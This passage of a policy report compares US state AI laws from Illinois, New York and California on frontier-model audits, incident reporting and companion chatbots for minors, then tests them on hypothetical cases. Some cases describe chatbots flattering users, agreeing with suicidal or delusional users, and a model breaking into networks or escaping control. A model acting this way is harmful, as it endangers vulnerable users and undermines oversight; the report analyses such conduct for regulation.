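The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents the company has published in redacted form. But the company can make the auditor read that material on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

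Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may make the same redactions if officials ask for access to the report, so only the company and the auditor are sure to see the full text. If the report described how a safeguard had failed, for example, the attorney general might learn that the company had departed from its plan but not how serious the failure was.

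The attorney general can still sue based on the redacted report, because breaking the safety plan is itself a violation. The act also exempts officials' unredacted copies from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

### Whistleblowers in Illinois

The Illinois act and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, and both protect only safety staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is therefore mistaken in describing Illinois's whistleblower rules as stronger because they require this channel. The Illinois act does let these employees report to the state's emergency management agency, while SB 53 does not list California's Office of Emergency Services as a place to report.

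Illinois's act forbids retaliation but, unlike SB 53, gives employees no right to sue over it. Nor does the act list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty. A safety researcher fired for reporting a danger would apparently have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place.

### Support and opposition

Anthropic and OpenAI both testified for SB 315, but a month earlier they had supported different bills. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead of a bill that OpenAI backed. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that the OpenAI-backed bill would have let developers avoid liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield.

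Schweikert reported that OpenAI, in its testimony on SB 315, cited the effort to create a national standard for the most capable models. Anthropic had asked for some of the amendments. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said "enforceable accountability matters more than ever", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both companies must already publish safety plans in California, and the audit will also apply to their large competitors.

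The Secure AI Project, which had supported joint bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, also helped shape the amendments. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Those findings came from the companies' own evaluations, which is a good reason to want an outside check. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the bill a positive development but worried that such modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm".

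Only large frontier developers need an audit, and a company that meets the $500 million revenue threshold can pay for one. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the coalition of start-ups that had opposed both California chatbot bills, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He said the $500 million threshold "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry.

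He had a better point about small companies that adapt someone else's open model. The Illinois act counts the original training run towards the 10^26-operation threshold and, unlike California's law, does not refer to the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use". A start-up that fine-tuned an open frontier model might therefore have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, although the act would not require it to be audited or subject it to civil penalties.

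### Whether there are enough auditors

The trade groups mainly objected that nobody is ready to do the audits. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that there are no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards for this work. TechNet said that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the first version of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour do the audits.

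Amendments now require an auditor to show competence and to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The act still sets up no licence or register of auditors. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but does not name any standards for frontier AI.

The NYU center replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the expertise. It also argues that an auditor can check whether a company followed its plan without first deciding what makes a model safe. That answers most of TechNet's objection, since an auditor needs little subjective judgment to establish whether a test took place before a release, though more to decide whether a company has "substantially complied" or whether its controls work. The center suggests that the emergency management agency could issue non-binding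 guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

Auditors' independence may be a bigger problem than their number. If there are five to eight large frontier developers, as Brookings estimates, Illinois needs only five to eight audits a year, and a few firms could do them all. But each firm might then depend on one or two clients for most of its income from this work. The rule on financial interests would not obviously prevent that, since the act allows developers to pay for their audits.

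### Do the three laws form a national standard?

The table sets out the main differences. The entries for California follow the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plan and audit January 2028 |
| Safety plan describes | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
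| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff, who can sue | No provision | Protects safety staff, with no right to sue under the act |
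| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| General power to make rules | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Duties under the act, if the federal rules also require audits |

When Hochul signed RAISE, she said that it and California's law created a "unified benchmark", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). After Illinois acted, Davis Wright Tremaine described a "de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described "essentially a national framework". Levi and colleagues instead see an emerging patchwork. Kudon thought the Illinois audit requirement broke with the idea that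 the three states were following the same framework.

The claim of a national standard is largely right for published documents. A developer is unlikely to write separate safety plans for Illinois and Texas, and Texans can read the plan and the audit summary online. Where deadlines differ, companies will probably work to the shortest. From January 2027, a company that must report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours will gain little by waiting 15 days to tell California.

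Enforcement and employee protection are not national. Only three attorneys general can enforce the laws, and incident reports go to officials in three states. A safety researcher in Seattle probably cannot rely on SB 53's right to sue, because California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside California, as Cooley notes.

The common standard also requires disclosure rather than safety, since none of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definitions and therefore its gaps, such as the one on stolen weights.

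The states may not all close those gaps at the same time. If California widens its list of critical safety incidents, as Newsom is considering, New York's office might be able to do the same by adopting a rule, but Illinois would have to pass another law.

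## Risk assessments and audits enter chatbot law, autumn 2026

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It combines the risk assessments and published documents required by the frontier laws with the limits on conversation in the earlier chatbot laws. On 28 October Hochul signed S 9051 in New York, which bans operators from offering certain listed features to minors but requires no risk assessment or audit.

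### From ballot measure to bill

After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its sponsor, Common Sense Media, proposed a California ballot initiative with similar rules. OpenAI responded in December 2025 with a rival initiative that largely copied SB 243. Under both proposals, whichever got more votes would win. According to CalMatters (2026), critics called OpenAI's move manipulative and thought it was meant to block stronger rules.

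On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Its main requirements included age assurance, yearly risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and safeguards against emotional dependence (Common Sense Media, 2026). It dropped Common Sense Media's proposed ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also dropped a clause that would have let families sue, according to a report that MEXC reposted. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on getting the measure onto the ballot.

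Some of Common Sense Media's former allies objected. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress, as LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported. CITED's John Bennett also complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated only with OpenAI, and that legislators would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure later.

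Padilla also worried that the measure would be hard to change later. He thought it would amend the state constitution, but Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* (2026) lists it as an ordinary statute. His concern was reasonable, since California replaced SB 243's rules for minors less than a year after adopting them. But a two-thirds vote was achievable, because Adam's Law passed with much more than that.

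When the California ballot measure was launched, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, said that ideally the legislature would act quickly itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). The sponsors later halted the measure. Two parallel bills, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 1119 and Assemblymembers Wicks and Bauer-Kahan's AB 2023, built on its framework, and by April Wicks's office (2026) was promoting them together. All three legislators eventually co-authored SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office.

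The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill in July unless legislators amended it. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom in a letter of 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill, which it linked to its work on the ballot measure. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had played any part in changing the bill. It also reported that a person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly the week before the bill passed.

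### Assessing a chatbot before release

CalMatters (2026) reproduces the enacted text. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers ChatGPT. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for each "covered harm", which means any of the following when a child's use of the chatbot causes it:

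- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Harm to one child is enough. But the reference to a reasonable child could be a problem, because the children at greatest risk may be those who are already depressed or delusional. An operator might argue that the same conversation would not have affected a typical 14-year-old. That argument would fail if the child was physically injured, because the first item would then apply.

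The operator must also describe its testing methods and any child-safety experts it consulted in developing them. If it used only public benchmarks (standard tests that any company can run), it must explain why it ran no others. It must take reasonable measures against the risks it has identified. For example, if tests show that a chatbot starts recommending fasts to a simulated 13-year-old after 40 messages about dieting, the operator can't just record the result and release the chatbot unchanged.

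The act does not set a level of remaining risk at which an operator must withhold the chatbot. An earlier version would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor, but the final text omits that duty.

An operator can keep its risk assessment private, but it must publish a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of how its chatbot prevents covered harms and how the company meets the act's main duties. An operator that bars minors doesn't need an assessment, but it must check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

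The act deletes SB 243's three duties toward minors and sets no delayed date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect in January 2027. The replacement duties start in July 2027. For the six months in between, California may require neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits, although SB 243's crisis protocol for users of all ages remains.

### Limits on time, memory and flattery

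By default, a minor can use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, counting all the operator's chatbots together. The operator must also turn off push notifications and, in most cases, memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a 17-year-old whose parents never sign up has to stop after two hours that day. She could still switch to a competitor's chatbot, because each operator counts only the time spent on its own chatbots.

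The rule on memory has two exceptions. A chatbot may use information needed for a child's safety, such as that the child talked about suicide last week. For users aged 16 or 17, the operator may leave memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop its safeguards from weakening over time. One such control would prevent the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky.

OpenAI had argued for keeping memory. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, wrote that memory helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns and lets teenagers continue long study projects without starting over. The study projects are the better argument, since the act already allows memory for safety. A parent will have to turn memory on for 13- to 15-year-olds.

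An operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output. These include encouragement of self-harm, romantic interest in the child, claims to be conscious, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A chatbot could praise a 12-year-old's poem for a vivid image, but it probably could not tell him every night that he is the best writer alive.

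The June version had a wider rule against "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined by how much they validated a user's preferences and undermined the user's judgment. That rule could have covered a chatbot that kept agreeing with a teenager's grievance against a friend without praising the teenager. The final rule probably does not cover this, although such agreement affected people's judgment in Cheng's experiments.

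### When an operator must tell a parent

Under the June version, an operator would by default have notified a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm. The final act narrows the trigger to a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. The operator can then choose between notifying a linked parent, if that would not put the child at risk of serious harm, and giving the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis helpline.

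An operator that provides the helpline connection in such a crisis need not tell the parent at that stage, although Padilla's office describes the act as requiring notice. There is a case for this flexibility, since some children are in danger at home and others would stop confiding in a chatbot that told their parents. But a parent who links an account expecting a warning could never get one.

The duty becomes stricter once the operator knows from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. It must then notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Those records would be the main evidence in a lawsuit like the Raines'.

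### Tools shared with the frontier laws

The table sets Adam's Law beside SB 53, California's frontier law.

| | SB 53 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Foreseeable harm to one child |
| Published document | Safety plan, which the company must follow | Child safety policy |
| Risk assessments | Large developers publish summaries | No duty to publish |
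| Incident reports | Developers report to the state | The public reports to operators and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | Every two years, for operators with at least $500 million in revenue until 2032 |
| Limits on what a model may produce | None | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output |
| Protection for employees who raise alarms | Safety staff | None |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; safety staff, over retaliation | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
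| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

Under both laws, a company tests its own product and publishes a document about its safeguards. The main difference is that SB 53 lets the developer choose its safeguards and then requires it to do what it promised, while the legislature wrote some safeguards into Adam's Law itself. Even an operator with a vague policy must enforce the two-hour limit and take measures against romantic messages.

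Incident reporting is weaker in the chatbot law. An operator must let outsiders report child-safety incidents to it, and by 2028 the attorney general must open a channel for public complaints. But if an operator discovers in its own logs that its chatbot gave dangerous dieting advice to 200 children, Adam's Law does not require it to tell the state. The failed joint bills could have required a report within 15 days. The June version would also have let the public read incident reports that others had sent to an operator.

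California's child-safety audit goes further than Illinois's by checking compliance with the act's duties, which are the same for every operator, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own plan. The California auditor also describes the tests of the company's safeguards, and could find, for example, that the daily limit resets whenever a child logs out.

Existing operators have until 1 January 2029 for their first audit, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption partly addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. But it probably covers most specialist companion apps, which lawmakers first set out to regulate, while ChatGPT's operator will need an audit.

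The attorney general receives only a company-written summary of the audit and must have cause to request the full report. The public gets a shorter summary. If the company's summary leaves out a problem, the attorney general may have no reason to request the full report. The act contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill, AB 1405. One version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, which gives the auditor a strong reason to be honest but does not stop the company from writing a misleading summary.

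Families have a stronger legal remedy than any in SB 53. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in crisis response, default settings, notices or the measures against harmful output, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The final text dropped the punitive damages that earlier versions allowed and, unlike SB 243, sets no fixed sum per violation, so a family will have to prove the amount of damages.

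Penalties under Adam's Law grow with the number of children affected. A negligent violation that affected 200 children could cost $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation, and one that affected 100,000 could cost $500 million.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's law with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of RAISE, also sponsored this bill, which the Assembly passed unanimously on 5 June (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026)). The Tech Oversight Project (2026) urged Hochul to sign the bill unchanged and stressed that the industry had not written it.

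The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts its replies. This definition plainly includes ChatGPT, which arguably was not a companion under New York's 2025 law. The exemptions for customer service and research tools apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else.

An operator may not provide a minor with a chatbot feature that does any of the following:

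- suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- offers personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
- engages in flattery or sycophancy;
- raises the user's emotions unprompted;
- uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before;
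- deceives minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help;
- puts engagement ahead of safety safeguards;
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material;
- simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general bans by regulation.

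The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, nine weeks after Hochul signed it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, although the first version also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost a developer far more than the fine.

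At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). But the law only restricts how a chatbot uses old information and does not require the operator to delete it. It also lacks California's exception for safety. If a boy mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot is apparently not allowed to take that into account on Wednesday, even to be more careful with him.

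### The objection that the list is vague

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the New York law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, in an interview with Levy for *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). She thought it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The problem arises in ordinary schoolwork. A history chatbot that speaks as Abraham Lincoln suggests that it is a human character. A mathematics chatbot that calls itself "your tutor" claims a professional relationship. If a child asks which of two opening sentences is better, "the second is clearer" is probably lawful, but "I prefer the second" looks like a personal opinion.

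California's law would allow an occasional bad reply from an operator that had taken reasonable measures. New York's has no such defence, and it covers features that produce forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that one "I'm so proud of you" is a mistake and not a design feature. That argument might succeed, but few companies will want to risk a $25,000 penalty per violation to test it.

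The attorney general can clarify the terms through regulations and decline to pursue trivial cases. Companies would still depend on that office's judgment, and many may give minors a flat, impersonal chatbot. Supporters would be content with that result, because such a chatbot can still help with schoolwork such as fractions without posing as a companion. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes Hochul's objection to chatbots that pretend to be a child's "friend or more".

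The ban on sycophancy is also broad, but it matches the experimental evidence more closely than California's rule on praise does. It could cover a chatbot that always takes the user's side in a quarrel, which is the behaviour researchers have tested.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Opponents of these laws can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that the state is choosing which replies a child may read. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require a compelling reason and the narrowest workable means. New York's rule on opinions would be hard to defend under that test. It lets a chatbot tell a 15-year-old how high a volcano is but apparently not that it finds volcanoes fascinating, and it is hard to see how the opinion would harm the child.

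Supporters answer that a chatbot is a product that generates text, that no person is expressing anything, and that the state can regulate dangerous products. Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was the first important test of this argument. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.

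That last point may matter most in later cases, because a reader's right to receive text does not obviously depend on whether a human wrote it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it because Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026, apparently including Garcia's (AlgeriaTech, 2026).

In a later challenge, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, called the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. But a federal judge refused to block it, finding that the balance of interests favoured the state "heavily", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling shows that AI companies can't count on a quick win, but it may not extend to harmless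 chatbot output, such as an opinion of a poem, because fake nude pictures injure the people they depict.

Nearly all of New York's chatbot law restricts content, which makes it more exposed to free-speech challenges than Adam's Law. Most of Adam's Law concerns testing, audits, time limits and memory, which depend little on what a chatbot writes. Its list of harmful outputs is more vulnerable, though the state has an obvious interest in keeping a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide. Both laws have severability clauses, so a court could strike down the rule on opinions and leave the one on self-harm in force.

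### Age checks and privacy

To treat minors differently, an operator must check adults' ages too. New York forbids the unsafe features for every user until the operator has determined that the user is not a minor. Adults can't simply state their age, because the operator may take a user's word only when the user claims to be under 18. An adult who wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about her depression will therefore have to prove her age to the company that stores the conversation.

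Collecting identity documents for age checks creates a serious privacy risk, because people tell chatbots things they would not want attached to their names, and the documents are worth stealing. New York reduces the risk by requiring a choice of methods, at least one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators may not use the age-check data for anything else and must generally delete it at once. These are good rules, but users can't easily tell whether a company follows them.

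California's method reveals less about users. The operator normally relies on the age range that a phone's operating system or app store sends under AB 1043, so it doesn't need to see a document. If no range is available, the operator must use the age determination required by the state's law on addictive social media feeds. It can also skip age checks and give everyone the protections for children. That option is the most private, but it would limit adults to two hours a day, which few companies will want.

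Recent rulings have favoured age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed states to require them for pornographic websites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick thinks the appeals court relied on a moral panic and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are more complicated. Adults and teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, health questions and news, so age checks on chatbots impede access to much more lawful speech than age checks on pornographic websites do.

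In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued on First Amendment grounds to block New York's law on addictive social media feeds (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The chatbot law, S 9051, borrows its age-check methods from that law. If NetChoice wins, S 9051 can fall back on its own rules for checking ages, but companies could use the same constitutional argument against those.

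## Which harms each kind of law reaches in December 2026

Most of the state laws on frontier models and companion chatbots have not taken effect yet, so whether they cover a harm depends partly on when it happens:

- In force by December 2026: New York's 2025 companion law, California's SB 53 and SB 243, Hawaii's chatbot law, and Connecticut's ban on retaliating against frontier developers' safety staff.
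- From 1 January 2027: New York's amended RAISE Act and its law on unsafe chatbot features (S 9051), most of Illinois's SB 315, and the chatbot laws of Washington and Oregon. Other states' chatbot laws also start in 2027.
- From 1 July 2027: the main duties of Adam's Law in California.
- From 1 January 2028: Illinois's requirements for safety plans and audits.

California is the only state that already has both a full frontier law and a chatbot law in force, so the test cases below are set there unless otherwise noted.

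### A teenager harmed after months of chats

A 16-year-old talks to a popular general assistant every night from January 2026. In the spring she tells it that she wants to die, and in November she seriously injures herself. SB 53 has no rule that covers her case. The assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot, and if so, SB 243 applies to its operator. The operator must then maintain a crisis protocol and refer her to help, and it must remind her to take breaks if it knows she is a minor.

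After the injury, SB 243 does not require the operator to tell her parents, report the case to the state or save the conversations. She can sue, but only for an injury that resulted from a violation. If the chatbot never gave her a hotline number, she has a fairly clear argument. If the operator only missed some break reminders, she would have to show that a reminder would have made a difference. If she had died, her parents would probably have to sue for her estate or argue that their own loss counts as an injury.

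In California, these remedies add to those under other law, so she could also bring the negligence and product liability claims that the Raines brought. In New York she could bring only those claims, because only the attorney general can enforce the companion law.

If the same thing happened a year later, Adam's Law would have required the operator to assess the risks to children and limit her time on the chatbot. Once the operator knew of a serious self-injury, it would have to notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations.

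### Fifty-one deaths linked to one model behaviour

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a frontier model, and the new version tends to agree with suicidal users that they have no future. Over three months, 51 adults die by suicide after separate conversations with it. This meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the harm must also arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model" doing one of the listed things, according to AGORA's copy of the act.

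The act does not define "incident". On the most natural reading, there were 51 incidents with one death each. The attorney general could argue that releasing the faulty update was the incident, which would place all 51 deaths in one incident. That argument is weak, because the act refers to something the model does, and the developer released the update.

Even if a court accepted the argument, the model's conduct would also have to be on the list. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. That leaves only conduct that would be murder or assault if a human had committed it. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and each user made their own decision between the conversation and the death.

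The list would also exclude some large accidents. If an AI agent running a hospital pharmacy made the same dosing error for 51 patients in one night, a court could easily call that a single incident. But an accidental error is not murder or assault, and the agent would not have escaped anyone's control. Relaxing the single-incident test would therefore not be enough to bring chatbot deaths under the frontier laws. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the same would be true there.

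The developer has no duty under these laws to report the 51 deaths. Families in California could sue individually under SB 243 if a violation had led to the death. If the victims were children and the deaths happened in late 2027, public prosecutors could seek up to $255,000 under Adam's Law for a negligent violation (51 × $5,000) or $765,000 for an intentional one.

### An adult whose delusions a chatbot feeds

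A 40-year-old man might become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot might agree with him for weeks. If he never mentions suicide, SB 243 would give him almost no protection, because its crisis referral depends on talk of suicide or self-harm and its rules against harmful design protect only minors. New York's law would require the chatbot to remind him every three hours that he is not talking to a human, but he would learn nothing new from this if he already knows it is a machine.

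Some of the laws that start in 2027 may cover more harms. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the twelve states extend crisis protocols to problems such as severe emotional crises. They also count at least eight other state laws on chatbots that are designed for mental health care or claim to provide it. Those laws would not normally cover a general assistant that makes no such claim.

Jacob Irwin can sue OpenAI without an AI statute. He lives in Wisconsin, which has no companion-chatbot law, and is suing on his own behalf. In his complaint, which Tech Justice Law (2025) published, he alleges "avoidable, design-based harms" and asks for damages and a court order to protect other users.

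### An attacker who planned with a chatbot

In February 2026 a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), seven families of people who were killed have sued OpenAI, alleging that the shooter had troubling interactions with ChatGPT beforehand. The province also sued the company in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

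SB 53 would not have covered the same events in California, however many people had died, because a human carried out the shooting and the act's weapons provision covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 243's protocol deals with suicide and self-harm, so a user who wrote only about killing other people would not trigger a referral. Neither California nor New York requires an operator to warn the police or the intended victims.

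New York's original companion-chatbot bill covered threats to others, but the enacted version does not. Several of the 2027 laws cover such threats, according to Tobey and colleagues, although a crisis-line number is a weak response to someone planning an attack.

California's SB 243 lets any "person" injured by a violation sue, not only users. A bystander wounded in an attack could try to sue under it if the attacker had also talked of suicide with the chatbot and the operator had no protocol, but it would be very hard to prove that a referral would have prevented the attack. The Tumbler Ridge families will probably have to rely on ordinary law, since the act is unlikely to apply to conversations in Canada.

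### A model that can break into hardened networks

Suppose a developer switches off a new frontier model's safeguards and tests it on a simulated company network with strong defences. The model breaks in without human help, and the developer gives it the highest danger rating in its safety plan.

The frontier laws were written for this kind of danger. The rating matters legally under SB 53 because the developer must follow its plan. If the developer commits in its plan to a certain safeguard for any model with that rating, it breaks the law by leaving that safeguard out. But it could still release the model if the plan allowed that.

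A break-in at a simulated company is not a critical safety incident. If a criminal used the model to attack a real bank and caused $2 billion in damage, SB 53 might cover the attack if the model carried it out alone after one instruction. It would not cover the attack if the criminal directed each step, unless the model also escaped someone's control.

When an attack counts, the developer must report it to the state. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the bank would have to sue under other laws.

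### A small companion app built on an open model

If two founders download an open model, one whose weights anybody can copy, and turn it into a companion app with 20,000 users, SB 53 does not apply to them because they have not trained a frontier model. If the model is a frontier model, SB 53 applies to its developer, but that company did not design the app's characters and does not see the conversations.

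California's SB 243 has no size threshold, so a small companion-chatbot startup must meet the same crisis-protocol requirement as OpenAI, and injured users can sue it. From January 2027, the startup must also keep minors from using the features New York lists as unsafe. From July 2027, it must assess risks to children in California, though it doesn't need an audit until 2032.

### An employee who reports skipped child-safety tests

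Suppose an engineer at a large AI company tells the attorney general that managers released a new chatbot without running the planned child-safety tests, and the company fires her. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 protects reports of dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk" and of violations of the act. Her report fits neither description, and she is not on the catastrophic-risk team.

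California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct. In December 2026, however, neither SB 53 nor SB 243 requires a company to test a chatbot's effects on children, so skipping the tests does not break either law. If the company had told the public that it ran them, an employee who reported the omission could argue that she was reporting a deceptive statement. From July 2027, releasing a new chatbot without the required risk assessment will violate Adam's Law, so the general law should then protect the same report.

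### The cases compared

| Case | Law in force now | Required before the harm | Required after the harm | Added in 2027 or 2028 | Who can sue under the law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager harmed over months | SB 243, on the operator | Crisis protocol; reminders if the operator knows her age | Nothing specific | Risk assessment, time limits, and saved chats after serious self-harm | Injured user |
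| 51 separate deaths | SB 243, on the operator | Crisis protocol | Nothing specific | Adam's Law, if the victims are children | Each injured person separately |
| Adult with delusions | SB 243, but barely | Notice that the chatbot is AI, if users would be misled | Nothing specific | Wider crisis protocols in some states | Injured user, but only if there was a violation |
| Attacker who planned with a chatbot | No direct rule | Nothing about violence to others | Nothing specific | Some protocols cover violence to others | Probably nobody |
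| Model that can break into networks | SB 53, on the developer | Safety plan and summaries of risk assessments | Report within 15 days, if the harm qualifies | 72-hour reports in New York and Illinois; Illinois audit in 2028 | Attorney general |
| Small companion app | SB 243, on the app's operator | Crisis protocol; reminders for known minors | Nothing specific | Adam's Law, with no audit until 2032; New York's ban on unsafe features | Injured user |
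| Skipped child-safety tests | General whistleblower law, on the employer | No duty to test | No retaliation for reporting suspected illegality | Skipping the risk assessment becomes illegal | Employee, if she reported suspected illegality |

### Harm to adults that no office adds up

There is a reasonable argument for placing lighter limits on what a chatbot may write to adults than to children. Adults are entitled to talk about what they like, and an operator with a general duty to prevent psychological harm might refuse to discuss grief, religion or politics. But this argument doesn't justify the lack of a requirement for companies to report adult deaths.

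SB 243's annual reports, which start in July 2027, count crisis referrals but not deaths. If a faulty chatbot update started causing deaths in January 2027, officials would see at most a change in referrals in these reports, and not until around July 2028.

States could require operators to report the deaths and serious injuries they learn of and the model version involved. Officials could then notice 51 similar cases without restricting anyone's conversations. A few reports would prove little, since some users of any popular product will die by suicide, but a sudden cluster after an update would be a good reason to investigate.

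### Small operators and chatbots without an operator

The law treats the two-person app much like a large company, but the founders may have no money to pay a judgment. A negligent violation of Adam's Law that affected 40 children could cost them $200,000. That might shut down the app and leave nothing for an injured child, who would have to sue separately. A foreign operator might ignore a California court.

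A teenager who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer may have no operator, because nobody is making a chatbot platform available to her. She also has no crisis protocol, age check or time limit. The company that published the model might face a product liability claim, but the frontier laws do not require it to make the model safe for conversation.

### Models used only inside a company

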